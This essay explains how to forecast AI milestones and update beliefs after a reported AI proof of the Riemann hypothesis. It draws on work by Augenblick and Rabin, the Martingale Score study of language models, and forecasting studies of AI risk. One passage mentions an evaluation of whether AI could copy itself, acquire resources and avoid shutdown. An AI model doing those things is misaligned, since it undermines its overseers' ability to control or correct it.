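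The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own check, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), and all 175,187 files passed. His 265-page guide for human readers was less complete, as it still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove outright.

### How surprised should people have been?

In July, Metaculus's central forecast for a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement it was about 2035. Mowshowitz says treating these as real-time predictions is slightly unfair, because many forecasters don't keep their entries up to date. He assumes the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

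Taken at face value, the forecast moved modestly. If the July date was around 2044 and the chance of a proof was the same every year, that chance was about 4 per cent a year. A date of 2035 implies about 8 per cent. The forecast chance therefore roughly doubled while AI made the first major advance on the zeros, solved a Millennium Problem and proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Old entries probably explain part of why it didn't rise more. But Häggström reports that Tao, who certainly followed the results, suggested 2050 only about a month before the proof.

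Other people were more open to an early proof. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, at dinner the evening before the announcement, someone asked him whether an AI proof was still several years off. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more, since the quasi-Riemann result already had most of the consequences for number theory. A reader of his blog had bet another reader a penny that somebody would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027, and wrote that the proof had been "very predictable". Such a small bet is weak evidence of confidence, and with so many people making predictions, somebody was bound to be right.

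The prediction markets were mixed. Early in 2026, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave a 20 per cent chance to a proof by a human and an AI working together, which is what happened, and 3 per cent to a proof by an AI alone. The market was small and used play money, but its forecast was much better than a date in the 2040s. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3 per cent in the spring, which proved right because a different company was first.

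The worst forecast came from Claude. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, it put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent and called anything above 0.5 per cent "badly miscalibrated". Bergal's half-life of 117 years for famous conjectures implies a chance of about 0.065 per cent over 40 days, so Claude's estimate was slightly below the historical rate, as if AI had made no difference to mathematics. The Metaculus date of 2035 implied a chance of about 0.9 per cent, which is 18 times Claude's estimate and above the level it had called miscalibrated.

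Claude later said its largest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask about the chance of a Riemann proof in the next 40 days unless something has happened. OpenAI's staff had reasoned better in September, when they started a large effort because of a rumour.

Even 0.9 per cent is a low probability, so a person who accepted the Metaculus forecast in early November should have updated very little in advance. The argument matters more for a broader milestone, such as AI solving some Millennium Problem. Suppose someone in late 2025 gave that a 40 per cent chance of happening before 2030, as Mayland nearly did, and said that it would raise their credence in a progress hypothesis to 0.6. Their credence should already have been at least 0.24 (0.4 × 0.6), almost a year before Navier–Stokes.

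### Should past lateness shorten current forecasts?

Forecasts of AI mathematics have often been too late. How far this justifies moving all current AI forecasts earlier depends on why the earlier ones were late. If people had not updated their entries, the remedy is to ignore old entries. If a forecast required journal publication or Clay's approval, part of the apparent lateness was not an error. If forecasters relied on the speed of human mathematicians, they need a new rate, which they can now begin to estimate from AI's record.

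Suppose a panel gives each of several AI milestones a 20 per cent chance. A reader thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the panel is reliable and such milestones happen 20 per cent of the time, and a 25 per cent chance that it is too cautious and they happen 60 per cent of the time. The reader should start by giving each milestone a 30 per cent chance. If one happens, the two views of the panel become equally likely, and the reader should raise the others to 40 per cent. A second, independent success would justify raising the rest to 50 per cent, but if it happened for the same reason as the first, the reader should stay at about 40 per cent. If the next milestone after the first success fails to happen, the reader should lower the rest to 33 per cent.

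Because past forecasts put milestones too late, it is reasonable to move a current forecast earlier, but only by a limited amount that depends on the number of independent surprises. Many results in 2026 were surprising, but most came from a few models at two companies, so they were not independent.

A single bet is even weaker evidence. Christiano first suggested that people who trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight if an AI won a gold medal. A commenter thought about 5 per cent more was appropriate, because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano agreed that his suggestion was unreasonable as a rule for others.

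The 2022 tournament also provides evidence against a general rule that forecasters expect technology too late, because they were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did. Moving all technology forecasts earlier because of what happened in AI would have made these errors worse.

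A better check is to compare a forecast with the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends, and even their combined forecasts did not clearly beat it. For AI benchmarks, a forecaster who expected progress to slow needed a reason for the slowdown. Trends are less helpful for a single theorem such as the Riemann hypothesis, because AI either has a proof or doesn't, and rising benchmark scores don't show when it will find one.

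Forecasters may also have corrected themselves already. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues shortened their timelines three times in 2026. Anyone who moves their November forecast even earlier, because past forecasts put milestones too late, may be counting the same evidence twice. Forecasters can also overcorrect, as Mowshowitz thinks traders on P versus NP did in the week after the Riemann proof.

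The correction is weaker for questions that are less like mathematics. In the tournament, people who did better on short-term questions were no more likely to hold a particular view of long-term risks, so having been right about Olympiad gold is little reason to trust someone's probability of human extinction.

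## Do people revise their beliefs as the theory requires?

A forecast may be wrong because the forecaster lacked information, or because they responded badly to the information they had. We can't tell which from the record of mathematical milestones, since nobody knows what a perfect reasoner would have forecast. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) found a way to test people's revisions without knowing what the right ones would have been. They compare how far a person's credence moves with how much more certain the person becomes. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is probably reacting to things that aren't evidence.

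### Movement and certainty

Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence. It is highest, at 0.25, when the credence is 0.5, and zero when the person is sure either way. If someone follows probability theory and starts from sound probabilities, their average movement over any period equals the average fall in their uncertainty.

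Suppose someone is going to toss two fair coins, one after the other, and an onlooker starts with a credence of 0.25 that both will land heads.

| Result | Credence that both are heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 |

In the first row, the movement is 0.25² + 0.5². The average movement across the four rows is 0.1875. The onlooker's uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 0.1875, and always ends at zero.

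The proof takes one line of algebra. If a credence changes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

By conservation of expected evidence, q is equal to p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero.

The right-hand side also shows which mistakes the test can find. There is too much movement on average if the credence tends to rise when p is below 0.5 or fall when p is above 0.5. The test therefore detects people who keep drifting back towards 0.5, such as a sceptic who starts low and is repeatedly impressed. It cannot detect any error in a change that starts at exactly 0.5, because 2p − 1 is then zero.

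The sceptic's own figures fail the test. They report 0.2, but they see a 60 per cent chance of a proof, after which they expect to be at 0.5, and they expect to be at 0.15 otherwise. Their expected movement is 0.055, yet they expect their uncertainty to rise by 0.041. If they started at 0.36, as the theorem requires, the expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty would both be 0.029.

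### How much movement is too much?

Augenblick and Rabin imagine a woman, Abigail, whose credence in a Republican victory at the next presidential election goes from 35 per cent to 54, then 78, then 44. Her movement so far is 0.21, and she is slightly less certain than when she started. This could happen to a perfect reasoner. Starting from 35 per cent, her movement up to the election should average 0.23. From 44 per cent she should expect another 0.25, which would bring the total to about twice that average. Movement can't be negative, so by the argument behind the 1/x limit it can reach twice its average up to half the time.

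A single series has to move much more than Abigail's to be strong evidence of an error. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a sound reasoner's credence starts at 0.5 and ends in certainty, the chance that its total movement exceeds about 2.07 is less than 5 per cent. Someone moving between 40 and 60 per cent would need 52 swings to exceed that threshold.

A single series of forecasts can't show that someone moved too little. Suppose a politician will win an election unless they make a gaffe in the next 100 days, and a forecaster starts with a credence of 0.5 that the politician will win. Each day without a gaffe raises the credence slightly. Half the time, no gaffe happens and the credence climbs to 1. Total movement, measured as the sum of squared daily changes, is then only 0.0026, about a hundredth of the average. The other half of the time, a gaffe sends the credence to zero in one large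 step. Someone who sees only the slow climb can't tell whether the forecaster updated correctly or too little.

The test therefore needs many series from many people. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 593,218 estimates that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The organisers encouraged volunteers to update their estimates but paid them for taking part, not for accuracy. On average, the volunteers' credences moved 20 per cent more than their gains in certainty justified. Random reporting errors could also produce extra movement, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain this much, typically about 13 percentage points for an estimate near 50 per cent.

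Some people also seem to change their estimates too much consistently. Volunteers who did so in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who made more estimates than average.

We can't tell from the 20 per cent figure whether the volunteers overreacted to new evidence or forgot some of what they knew. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, reasoners who gave each new piece of evidence 15 per cent too much weight moved 16 per cent too much. Reasoners who weighed the evidence correctly but gave their previous belief only 95 per cent of its proper weight at each step moved 14 per cent too much.

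Forecasts can be well calibrated, meaning that events given an 80 per cent chance happen 80 per cent of the time, and still move too much or too little. A forecaster who forgets everything except the latest piece of evidence can be well calibrated but move far too much. A baseball website's algorithm estimated each team's chance of winning after every play, and its estimates were well calibrated but moved 7 per cent too little.

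Betting prices followed the theory more closely than the volunteers did. In about 286,000 sporting events on the exchange Betfair, prices moved 4.6 per cent too much, and only 1.2 per cent too much after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. This suggests that a market can cancel out many individual errors, at least in sports, where bettors get results quickly and often. Bettors get much less practice with questions about AI in 2030.

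### Weak news and strong news

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) argue that people usually know which direction news should move their beliefs but have only a rough idea of how far. People therefore treat news as moderately strong, overreacting to weak news and underreacting to strong news, and an average can hide these opposite errors.

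In their first experiment, a computer picked one of two decks of cards with equal probability. One deck had more spades than diamonds, and the other had more diamonds than spades. Each of 500 participants saw a card from the chosen deck and estimated the probability of each deck. If 60 per cent of one deck and 40 per cent of the other are spades, a spade has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should raise the credence in the deck with more spades from 50 to 60 per cent. The experimenters used 16 strengths of evidence, from almost evenly mixed decks to decks with about 95 per cent of one suit.

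Nearly all the participants revised their beliefs in the right direction. But they treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. Strength here means the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 20 had the effect of a ratio of about 7, and participants who should have gone from 50 to 95 per cent stopped at about 88. They overreacted when decks had less than about 64 per cent of one suit, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, and underreacted when decks had more.

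Earlier researchers had mostly found underreaction, but they had mostly studied strong evidence. None of the 21 comparable papers in a leading survey used evidence weaker than a 60 per cent deck. In a second experiment, 500 people each started some rounds at a probability of a half, some at a third and some at a quarter, and the same pattern appeared.

Cards are an artificial test, so Augenblick and colleagues also recruited 500 basketball fans. The fans read about a game between two unnamed teams and estimated each team's chance of winning after every scored or missed shot. Early in a game, a basket is weak evidence of who will win, but later it can be strong evidence. Compared with a calculator built from past games, the fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times their proper weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds. Prices in sports betting and stock options also moved too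 much when the outcome was far off and traders learned little about it from daily news. In the last two weeks before an option expired, its price moved about the right amount or too little.

The errors were smaller among people who did better on a short reasoning test, and they shrank with practice. The errors also affected how much evidence people bought. In a 2023 version of the work, Augenblick and colleagues reported letting participants buy cards before guessing the deck. Most bought at least one card even when the evidence was too weak to be worth the price. When the evidence was strong enough to justify buying three, 81 per cent bought fewer.

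If people treat news about AI in the same way, underreaction to strong evidence is the error that would make a milestone surprising. Suppose someone gives a full proof a 10 per cent chance. An AI then proves a closely related theorem, a result that is eight times as likely if the full proof is coming as if it isn't. Their credence should rise to 47 per cent. If they react as the card players did on average, it will rise only to about 34 per cent, and the full proof will surprise them more than it should. The Metaculus forecast moved slowly after the quasi-Riemann result, which fits this pattern, although old entries may partly explain the slow movement.

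A person who instead overreacts to weak news, such as every product launch, would change their mind too often between milestones. If most of the launches are impressive, the person may also become too confident that the milestone will be reached.

The experiments also suggest that people whose credence jumps when a strong milestone arrives are not necessarily overreacting. A proof with a likelihood ratio of 8 should raise someone's credence from 20 to 67 per cent, but the card players' average reaction would raise it only to 54. A larger jump would need another explanation, such as fear or the belated use of older evidence. But the card experiments are a poor guide to how people react to frightening news, because the cards gave players nothing to fear.

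### Do language models revise their beliefs predictably?

Forecasters increasingly use language models, which can make mistakes of their own. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's starting belief predicts which way it will revise that belief as it reasons. For each question, they recorded the model's probability at the start of a reasoning step and how much it changed by the end, then fitted a straight line relating the change to the starting probability. For a perfect reasoner, the line would be flat, because the changes would average zero from any starting point. A positive slope means that high starting probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, as would happen if the model's reasoning favored evidence for its starting belief.

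He and colleagues took questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, using only those whose answers became known after the models were trained. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, each with three sets of instructions. Since models often misreport their own confidence, a separate model read their reasoning and scored the confidence expressed in it. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human readers.

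When the models reasoned by themselves, the slope was positive in all 18 combinations and statistically significant in 15. It averaged 0.037 per step, so if one question started 80 percentage points higher than another, its revision was about 3 points higher. These differences can add up over a long chain of reasoning. On forecasting questions, the effect was smaller when the models were told to think critically than when they were told to defend their first answer, but it did not disappear.

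Debate worked better. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero, and 12 were slightly negative.

A positive slope can be justified if a model's first answers are too cautious, because further thought should then push them towards 0 or 100 per cent and make them more accurate. But He et al. found that the combinations with steeper slopes made worse forecasts, and those with a slope of about 0.04 typically did worse than someone who answered 50 per cent every time.

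A reasoner who raises high estimates and lowers low ones changes them too little for the certainty they gain, whereas the human volunteers changed theirs too much. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the volunteers were responding to news, while He et al. tested models only on reasoning without new evidence. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but someone who asks a model about a future milestone still has a reason to ask for the opposite case as well.

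### Changes of mind about AI

Few people have described revising their beliefs about AI in as much detail as Carlsmith. He first estimated a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, then more than doubled it. Assuming he still gave advanced systems a 65 per cent chance of arriving by 2070, his confidence that building them would not lead to catastrophe fell from about 92 per cent to below about 85.

Carlsmith later noticed that the 5 per cent also implied that he was probably already near the highest level of worry he would ever endorse. He doubts he would have agreed with this if asked.

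Carlsmith found the same gap in his reactions to language models. He had expected them to improve quickly, yet part of him was surprised when he used the new ones. He had talked to Apple's voice assistant Siri, but had never pictured talking to a much smarter version. A friend suggested calling this "noticing your non-confusion". In these cases, unlike in an ordinary surprise, his expectations were right, but he had not been using them.

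The larger pattern Carlsmith describes, in which unworried people became much more worried after trying GPT-4, is a drift from low credences towards the middle. The movement test is good at finding this kind of error. But people who try a new model and stay unworried rarely say so, so the changes of mind that Carlsmith noticed may not be typical. To find out, researchers would need to choose a group in advance and record everyone's credences before and after several releases, including those of people who became less worried.

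### The jump on P versus NP

After the Riemann proof, traders betting real money raised the chance they gave to somebody resolving P versus NP before 2028 from 5 per cent to more than 50 within about a week. By the 1/x limit, a sound price of 5 per cent has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching 50. The jump makes the old price look doubtful but doesn't prove it wrong. If 1,000 markets stood at 5 per cent, as many as 100 could reach 50 even if every price were sound, and people would talk about those. Mowshowitz, for example, had not heard of the P versus NP market until he saw a post about its jump.

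He called the move an overreaction, but he thought the old price should have been above 5 per cent, and had no strong opinion on the new price for 2028. The three judgements are compatible. Suppose the right price was 30 per cent before the proof and 50 per cent after it. Then the proof justified only 20 points of the rise, and the other 25 corrected an earlier mistake. If traders had updated in advance, the price would have jumped less and ended at the same level.

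The old price of 5 per cent already allowed for some effect from AI. It was about eight times the chance of a resolution in those 13 months at the historical rate for famous conjectures, which was about 0.65 per cent.

Mowshowitz had firmer objections to the prices for other dates. He thought traders were wrong to give a verified resolution in the last 37 days of 2026 as much as a 16 per cent chance, and that the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low. The short-term price is hard to reconcile with the price for 2028. If the chance were the same every day, 16 per cent in 37 days would imply about 85 per cent by the end of 2027.

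Traders could justify both prices if they suspected that somebody already had a proof and would soon announce it. Patrick McKenzie, whose post drew attention to the jump, had not traded, partly because he did not think he had better access to rumours than the buyers. A price can therefore rise because of what traders suspect other traders know, as well as because of the proof itself. This is another reason an outsider can't call the jump irrational from its size alone.

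### When a price barely moves

Mowshowitz ended his post on the Riemann proof with a section headed "The Market Does Not Care". A muted reaction is as hard to interpret as a large one. Suppose a company's shares would be worth $200 each if AI will do most AI research by 2030, and $100 if not. Investors think the two are equally likely, so the price is $150. If they had been 95 per cent sure the proof was coming, its arrival could add at most about $2.60, because they had already allowed for it. If they thought the proof had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, the price would rise to about $152. If they ignored the news, the price would stay at $150, even if the correct ratio was 4 and the price should have risen to $180.

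The first explanation, that investors already expected the proof, is hard to believe because forecasters' central date was still 2035 a week earlier. But investors could have expected rapid progress in AI without expecting this theorem, in which case they would have learned little from the proof that mattered for profits. The second explanation, that investors judged the proof irrelevant, is also reasonable, since the theorem has little immediate commercial use and its bearing on AI research is disputed. A broad share index could also have stayed flat because investors expected gains for some companies and losses for others.

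If investors ignored the proof, share prices should adjust later. Augenblick and colleagues cite evidence that after a company reports earnings, its share price often keeps moving in the same direction for some time, as if investors had reacted too little at first. A slow rise in AI companies' share prices would fit that explanation, but it would be weak evidence because many other things affect those prices.

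Forecasts of general AI pose the same problem. In November, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues moved their dates earlier, but this was after METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, so the shift is poor evidence of how much the proof itself changed anyone's beliefs.

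## How can a forecaster take a foreseeable milestone into account today?

A forecaster who writes down in advance what a milestone would do to their beliefs can later separate its effect from that of other news. They can also see at once whether their present view already allows for it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the progress hypothesis, and a milestone with a deadline that other people could check.
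2. Write down a credence for the milestone, a credence for the hypothesis if the milestone happens in time, and a credence for the hypothesis if it doesn't.
3. Average the last two, weighted by the chances of the milestone happening and not happening, and compare the result with one's stated view.
4. If they clearly differ, find the number with the weakest support and change it.
5. Record which details of the achievement would alter the plan, and when to look at it again.

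Many people fail at the first step. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, observes that they say AI can never reason, which nobody can refute, instead of something checkable, such as that it will never beat a human at Go. He put about 30 checkable questions online. Half ask for a probability and half for a range that the person is 90 per cent sure contains the answer. He offered to email people their answers every January from 2026 to 2030, so that they don't forget what they used to think impossible. But the questions are about what AI will do, so the answers give only the first of the three credences in step 2.

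### A worked case: the mass gap

The Yang–Mills problem, one of the Millennium Problems, concerns the theory that describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A full solution must show that the theory is mathematically well defined and has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the first part in October 2026. The second part was still open in late November.

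The milestone might be that, by 31 December 2027, an AI system has produced most of a proof settling the mass gap problem and a proof checker or a panel of outside mathematicians has accepted it. It should not depend on Clay's approval, which takes years, or on the $1 million prize. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI will not seek the prize for Navier–Stokes.

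The hypothesis is again that AI will do most AI research by 2030. The forecaster gives the proof a 50 per cent chance, and would put the hypothesis at 0.6 after a proof and 0.3 after a missed deadline. They don't go above 0.6 because they have already learned a lot from the Riemann hypothesis, which the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls "the most classical and compelling" of the seven challenges. The two credences average 0.45, but when a friend asks how likely the hypothesis is, the forecaster says 0.35.

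The forecaster could remove the conflict by raising their current credence from 0.35 to 0.45. Or they could keep it and lower the chance of a proof to 17 per cent, the credence after a proof to 0.4, or the credence after a missed deadline to 0.1. The last change is hard to justify, because one theorem staying open for another thirteen months would be weak evidence about AI research. A 17 per cent chance looks low for a problem that AI half solved in October, although OpenAI's agents also tried it in September without settling it. The credence of 0.6 after a proof depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics, which the forecaster has thought about. They settled on their current credence in the spring, before AI had solved any Millennium Problem, and have repeated it since. The current credence has the weakest support, so they raise it to 0.45.

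They should also plan for nothing happening. If a proof is equally likely to come on any day until someone finds it, and no other relevant news arrives, their credence should fall like this:

| Date, with no proof so far | Chance of a proof by the deadline | Credence in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2026 | 50% | 0.45 |
| Mid-March 2027 | 41% | 0.42 |
| Mid-June 2027 | 29% | 0.39 |
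| Late September 2027 | 16% | 0.35 |
| End of December 2027 | 0% | 0.30 |

By late September the forecaster's estimate would be back at 0.35, and three months later it would be lower. It makes sense to put these dates in a calendar, because no headline will prompt the forecaster to look again.

The forecaster also needs separate plans for different kinds of proof. For Navier–Stokes, Daily Baltic reports the kind of details a plan should cover: computing and electricity cost an estimated $10 million or more, and the mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute as subject experts. The forecaster might plan to move to 0.75 if AI finds the proof without a specialist's help, and to 0.5 if a specialist chooses the route. If they think a specialist is 60 per cent likely to be involved, the weighted average is 0.6.

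### Plans and bets made in public

*Some of my predictable updates on AI*, written in October 2023 after its author had skimmed Carlsmith's essay, is a similar exercise for the year or so ahead. Most entries give an uncertainty, what the author expects, what would violate that expectation, and how much a violation should change their views. For example, the author gave a 70 per cent chance that by the end of 2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind would both have adopted responsible scaling policies, which tie a company's safety measures to what its models can do. If that did not happen, the author would become moderately more worried, unless something else, such as an end to gains from bigger models, had made the policies less important.

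The author expected that autonomous AI agents online would be worrying when they appeared, and wrote "I'm trying to price that in now". They thought AI-enabled interference in the 2024 US election was 65 per cent likely, but planned mostly to ignore it unless it led to new policies or research. The technology and people willing to misuse it already existed, so whether the interference happened would reveal little about AI.

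The plan is hard to check because the author labels the updates "slight", "medium" or "substantial" and gives no starting credence. Nobody can average the updates and compare the result with what the author believed at the time.

The author also worried that the exercise "might make it more difficult to change my beliefs properly later", for instance if election interference turned out to matter in a way they had not imagined. Someone who has published a plan does have a reason to defend it. When a reader objected that would-be bioterrorists face bigger obstacles than a lack of knowledge, the author replied that they were now much less certain that language models add to the danger. This shows that a new argument could change the author's mind, but not whether they would drop a planned reaction to an event.

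*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a 2023 bet between its author, Kelvin, who backed AI, and Michael Vassar. Kelvin thought that once AI could beat humans at mathematics, humans would have no fundamental advantage left. Kelvin complained that many people were in a "superposition state" in which their beliefs could settle anywhere after the event without them being surprised, and wanted them to commit to a view beforehand. When Vassar asked what Kelvin would conclude if AI did not even come close, Kelvin answered that superintelligence would be further away and that better search methods would matter more than bigger models.

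Some readers did state their expectations in advance. One expected AI that was extremely good at mathematics and incompetent at most real-world tasks. That reader could keep the same view after AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025 without changing their criteria. Another wrote that a gold medal in 2023 would make them expect transformative AI well before 2030. Someone remembered an earlier statement, apparently Christiano's, about raising the probability only to 40 per cent by 2040 after a gold by 2025, and asked what had changed. The earlier date of the medal could explain part of the difference, but nobody could have asked the question without a record of the earlier forecast.

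However, a bet on a medal pays out on whether AI wins it, and the dispute was mostly about what a win would show. Two people who both think a medal is 90 per cent likely have nothing to bet on, even if one thinks a win would be a sign that superintelligence is coming and the other thinks it would mean nothing. They need to bet on a later outcome and cancel the bet if AI doesn't win the medal. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has similar public questions, which pair four possible events with the question of whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

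### How far would short-term events move people?

The Metaculus questions come from a Forecasting Research Institute study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The researchers spoke to 21 experts and three superforecasters in interviews of about an hour. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named a reasonably likely event, for example by 2030, that would change their estimate, and a later event that would change it again if the first had happened. The researchers turned these answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters helped choose the most informative.

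The score for a question is the share of a person's uncertainty that they can expect the answer to remove. Using logarithms this time, the uncertainty in a credence p is

h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Like p(1 − p), it is highest at 0.5. For an event E and a hypothesis H, the score is

1 − [P(E)h(P(H|E)) + P(not-E)h(P(H|not-E))] / h(P(H))

The mass-gap question scores only about 7 per cent for the forecaster above, although either answer would move them by 15 percentage points.

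The best question from the interviews, about AI causing large-scale deaths and society responding ineffectively, scored 6.3 per cent on average, which means it would leave about 94 per cent of the uncertainty in place. None of the ten popular questions from forecasting sites scored above 0.3 per cent. Among questions due for an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. With so few raters, though, one person with a strong opinion could raise a question's score a lot.

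The institute had already tried to find short-term questions that would settle a disagreement about AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. Some of those who changed their estimates gave recent news as the reason.

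The participants scored 37 questions, all but one due for an answer by 2030. One of the best for narrowing the gap between opponents was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer would be expected to narrow a typical pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people on their own side would change their minds. That question is little use as a milestone, because a forecaster would still want to know what had persuaded them.

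One of the events has since happened. The participants had estimated the chance that by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Problem, the Collatz conjecture (a puzzle about sequences of whole numbers) or one of the problems David Hilbert set in 1900 that was still open. The median sceptic thought this 20 per cent likely, and the median worried participant 10 per cent. The median sceptic would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12 per cent if it happened and 0.10 per cent if it didn't. The median worried participant would put it at 20 per cent if it happened and about 24 per cent if it didn't. They spent at most ten minutes on each of these forecasts, but on these figures neither group had much reason to change its mind about catastrophe in advance, or has much reason to now.

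People may also expect the same event to change their views in opposite directions. If METR found the dangerous abilities, seven of the 22 participants would become much more worried and two would become much less worried. The estimate of one of those two, whom the study calls Ume, would drop from 60 per cent to 3 per cent. Ume doubted that anyone would risk such an open test, and thought that a system that passed it would most likely already be safe. A useful plan therefore records the reasoning as well as the probability.

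Rosenberg and colleagues checked whether each person's figures were possible. They asked for a credence in catastrophe, a credence in the event and a credence in catastrophe if the event happened, then calculated the credence in catastrophe if it didn't. When the result was negative, they asked the person to revise. They eventually discarded only 13 of 647 sets of figures. But the forecaster in the mass-gap example would also have passed this check, because credences of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.6 imply a credence of 0.1 after a missed deadline, which is possible. The conflict appears only when the forecaster separately gives 0.3 for that last credence.

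One sceptic in the study did update in advance. This person had put the probability of catastrophe at one in 100 million. On a call, they guessed a 50 per cent chance that events in the next seven years would change their estimate, almost certainly upwards. They then wrote "maybe that means my forecast is too low", and were inclined to raise it tenfold. A tenfold increase would be about right if they expected a 50 per cent chance of a roughly twentyfold rise and no change otherwise. They finished at one in a million, and admitted there was "very little in the way of logic" behind the last step.

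So far, neither side has a better forecasting record to support its argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute has also begun to track changes of mind. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), its panel answered a question from summer 2025 again, so the results show both people who became less concerned and people who became more concerned.

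### Acting before the milestone

Deciding what to believe about a milestone is separate from deciding when to act. Suppose a government has a credence of 0.45 that AI will do most AI research by 2030. It could spend £10 million now on inspectors for automated AI research, which will save £30 million if the hypothesis is true and nothing otherwise. Spending now is therefore worth £3.5 million on average. If the government instead waits to see whether AI settles the mass gap by the end of 2027, it will spend only after a proof, when its credence is 0.6 and spending is worth £8 million on average. The chance of a proof is one half, so waiting is worth £4 million, slightly more than spending now. But if the delay reduces the possible saving to £24 million, waiting is worth only £2.2 million, and spending now is better, even though the government's credence today is still 0.45.

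In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that people who wait for an agreed signal before working on the dangers of general AI will never get one. He started from a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks the students feared looking foolish more than they doubted the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, but everyone hears it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

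Yudkowsky expected nothing to play this role for AI, partly because experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. AI researchers always work on whatever is still difficult, so their work will feel difficult until near the end. After any success, critics can also say that the task was easier than it looked. He accepts that they will often be right, because the first impressive things AI does will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated.

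Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers, one of which was emptying a dishwasher with a robot without breaking anything. Yudkowsky concluded that confident claims that advanced AI was far off were not based on a worked-out model of progress.

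Yudkowsky's historical cases are weaker evidence than they look because he chose people who turned out to be wrong. He acknowledges that others said flight was decades away when it really was. The cases show that statements that a technology is decades away carry little information, but they don't show that general AI was near in 2017. A signal can also be useful without convincing everyone. Yudkowsky revised his own views after a computer beat the best human players at Go, and a forecaster with a written plan can do the same even if nobody else agrees. But so far he has been right that people wouldn't agree. When AI proved the theorem that people had most often named as a warning sign, Marcus compared it to a computer winning at chess.

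Whether people should act now depends on how long preparation takes and how much harm delay would do, so the lack of an alarm isn't enough reason by itself. Yudkowsky has a better argument for starting early, taken from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If people knew that aliens would land in thirty years, they would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who prefers to wait should be able to produce a schedule of what to start and when, and that anyone who can't is probably procrastinating.

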